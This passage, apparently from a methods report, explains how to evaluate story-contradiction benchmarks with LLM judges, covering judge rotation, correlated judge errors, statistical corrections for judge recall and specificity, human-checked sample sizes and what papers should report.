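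Having every judge read every story multiplies the cost. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. The program shuffles the items and assigns the judges in turn, so each judge reads an equal share of every model's output. The total cost is the same as for a single judge.

Rotation works because much of the difference between judges is that some are consistently stricter than others. On MT-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself an average of 8.02 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99. Adding questions doesn't remove such a difference, but averaging an equal number of verdicts from each judge subjects every model to the same average strictness.

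Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of allocating five judge requests per MT-Bench question. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first using the complete data from all five judges.

| Use of the five requests | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A random judge scores each answer | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
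| Judges rotate over five answers | 20% |

Rotation also lowered score variance by 27–40% compared with random assignment. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed which model ranked first in 20% of cases, while the other three methods never did.

Suppose three judges flag an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 errors per story, respectively, for the same writer. If each judge reads a third of the stories, the overall average will be about 0.5, the same as if all three had read every story. It makes sense to give one judge all the stories written from the same prompt, so that the writers face the same standard on each prompt. Rotating the judges would reduce self-preference but not remove it. If one of five judges favours its own model's stories, about a fifth of that advantage remains in the model's average.

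Zhu and colleagues measured success by agreement with the full panel, not with people. If all the judges mistake flashbacks for contradictions, rotating the judges will reproduce that error.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If they all miss the same contradictions, the majority finds no more than a single judge does.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on a task similar to finding contradictions. Nine models from seven families labelled pairs of sentences as implication, contradiction or neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the right answer, and the sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed.

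On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset of the same kind, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, less often than its best member at 84.2%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs in the main dataset. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. In about half of the 51, the judges reported a contradiction where people didn't, although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictions. If story judges have the same tendency, a panel could unanimously report a false alarm.

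The effective number of judges summarizes how much information a panel provides. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

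Newer models can be more accurate and still share their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't ensure independent mistakes, although it does avoid a panel made up entirely of models related to the one that wrote the story.

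Adding weaker judges made the errors less correlated but didn't always improve the verdicts. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On one dataset, its majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Researchers need a sample with known answers to tell which panel works best for their task.

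If ten judges who share mistakes each read 100 stories, a significance test that treats their 1,000 votes as independent will overstate the evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared such a test with one that treated each item as a single observation. In 28% of their samples from one dataset, only the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference. A test comparing story writers should likewise treat each story as a single observation.

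### Correcting the share of flagged stories

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its overall results without knowing which verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends for this correction a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

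Let *π* be the true share of stories with a contradiction, *r* the judge's recall and *s* its specificity, the share of clean stories that it leaves unflagged. The share of stories that it flags is

*p* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *s*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

If the judge flags 30% of stories, with a recall of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share of faulty stories is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%. As a check, if 50 of 100 stories are faulty, the judge flags 27.5 of the faulty ones and 2.5 of the clean ones, for a total of 30.

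Recall here is the share of faulty stories that the judge flags, which can differ greatly from the share of errors it finds. A judge that has a 55% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, flags 55% of stories with one error but 98% of stories with five. Researchers therefore can't plug the recall from a test with five planted errors per story into this formula.

### How many stories people need to check

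Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from stories that people have checked. If the judge reads *n* stories, and people have checked another *m*₁ faulty and *m*₀ clean ones, the squared standard error of the corrected share is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *π*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *π*)²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

The table applies this, with Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, to a judge that reads 2,000 stories and flags 30% of them. In every row, the measured recall is 0.55 and the measured specificity is 0.95. Half of the checked stories are faulty.

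| Stories checked by people | 95% interval for the true share of faulty stories |
|---|---|
| 40 | 23% to 74% |
| 200 | 38% to 62% |
| 1,000 | 44% to 56% |

Without the correction, the interval would be 28% to 32%, which looks precise but is far from the true value. With 200 checked stories, having the judge read more stories barely helps, because even an unlimited number would narrow the corrected interval by less than two percentage points.

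A judge this weak may not be worth using for this purpose. If people read 200 randomly chosen stories and found 100 of them faulty, the interval would be about 43% to 57%, narrower than the corrected judge's interval with the same number of checked stories. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to improve on human readers alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough.

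Planting errors reduces the human work because the faulty stories are known in advance. The checked sample doesn't need the same share of faulty stories as the benchmark for the correction to work, so half of the sample can be faulty. But the judge must have the same recall on the sample as on the benchmark, and judges probably find planted errors more easily than natural ones. If so, the corrected share of faulty stories would be too low.

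The correction is especially unstable when flags are rare. In ConStory-Bench, the judge flagged at most 9% of GPT-5's stories. If it flagged 9% and its recall for faulty stories is 0.55, the corrected share of faulty stories would be 16% at a specificity of 1, 8% at 0.95, zero at 0.91 and negative at 0.90. People would have to check hundreds of clean stories to distinguish these cases.

### Why each writer needs its own error rates

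Using the same recall and specificity to correct the results for every writing model can make a comparison less accurate than no correction if the judge is better at assessing one model than another, though it takes less work than measuring them for each model. In the earlier example of a judge that missed more of its own model's errors, using an average recall for both models doubled the false gap between them.

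Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
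| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error in the raw verdicts and still produced an interval that excluded zero. The error grew because the formula divides by *r* + *s* − 1, which is small when the judge is weak and so magnifies any mistake in the error rates. This denominator was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and it would be 0 for a judge that flags at random.

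PPI++, a different correction, starts with an estimate from the human labels for a model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so the result relies more on the human labels instead of becoming extremely unstable. Here PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

Estimating a separate error rate for each model or system takes a lot of reading in a large story benchmark. ConStory-Bench covers 33 models and systems, so checking 200 stories for each would mean reading 6,600 stories. It is more realistic to check stories by the few models whose order matters most and report raw flag rates for the rest.

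### Error counts need a different correction

The Rogan–Gladen formula applies when each story as a whole is classed as either faulty or clean. It can't directly correct a count of errors, because it uses the judge's specificity, which requires a countable set of items without errors. A story has no fixed number of contradictions that the judge could have reported but rightly didn't.

For counts, researchers can measure the false alarms per 10,000 words and use

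true error density = (flagged density − false-alarm density) / recall

Recall here is the share of individual errors that the judge finds. If a judge flags 0.50 errors per 10,000 words, including 0.10 false alarms per 10,000 words, and its recall is 0.55, the true density is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.55, or about 0.73 errors per 10,000 words. Researchers again have to measure the false-alarm density and recall on stories by the same writer. Lee and colleagues' interval doesn't cover this calculation, but researchers can estimate an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the judged and the checked stories and recalculating the density.

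### What to report

Common standards for reporting such results are still developing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. For a judge of story contradictions, a paper should include at least the following:

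- **Judge version and settings.** The name "o4-mini" isn't enough if the vendor updates the model. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives the vendor's identifier and the access date for each closed model. The temperature and reasoning budget also belong here.
- **Other uses of the judge.** A checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks whether a model evaluated other models' outputs, annotated other text, or did both. In ConStory-Bench, o4-mini judged the stories and also helped create the writing prompts.
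- **Prompts and parsing.** Readers need the full prompts, the schema, and the rules for merging duplicates and checking quotations.
- **Parse-failure rate.** This should be separate for each judge and each writing model, with an explanation of how the score treats missing replies. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, reports that 99.50% of GPT-5.5's judgments were valid and 95.47% of Claude Opus 4.7's.
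- **Repeat runs.** Ayyagari recommends at least five, along with the share of verdicts that changed and the scores from every run.
- **Human-checked sample.** The paper should state how many stories by each writer people checked, how they were chosen, and how well the readers agreed with each other. It should also give the judge's recall and specificity, or its false-alarm density if the score is a count.
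- **Intervals.** Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected, and which sources of uncertainty its interval covers. If the judge's error rates differ clearly between two writers, the paper should make a weaker claim about which writer is better, not pick the correction with the most favourable result.
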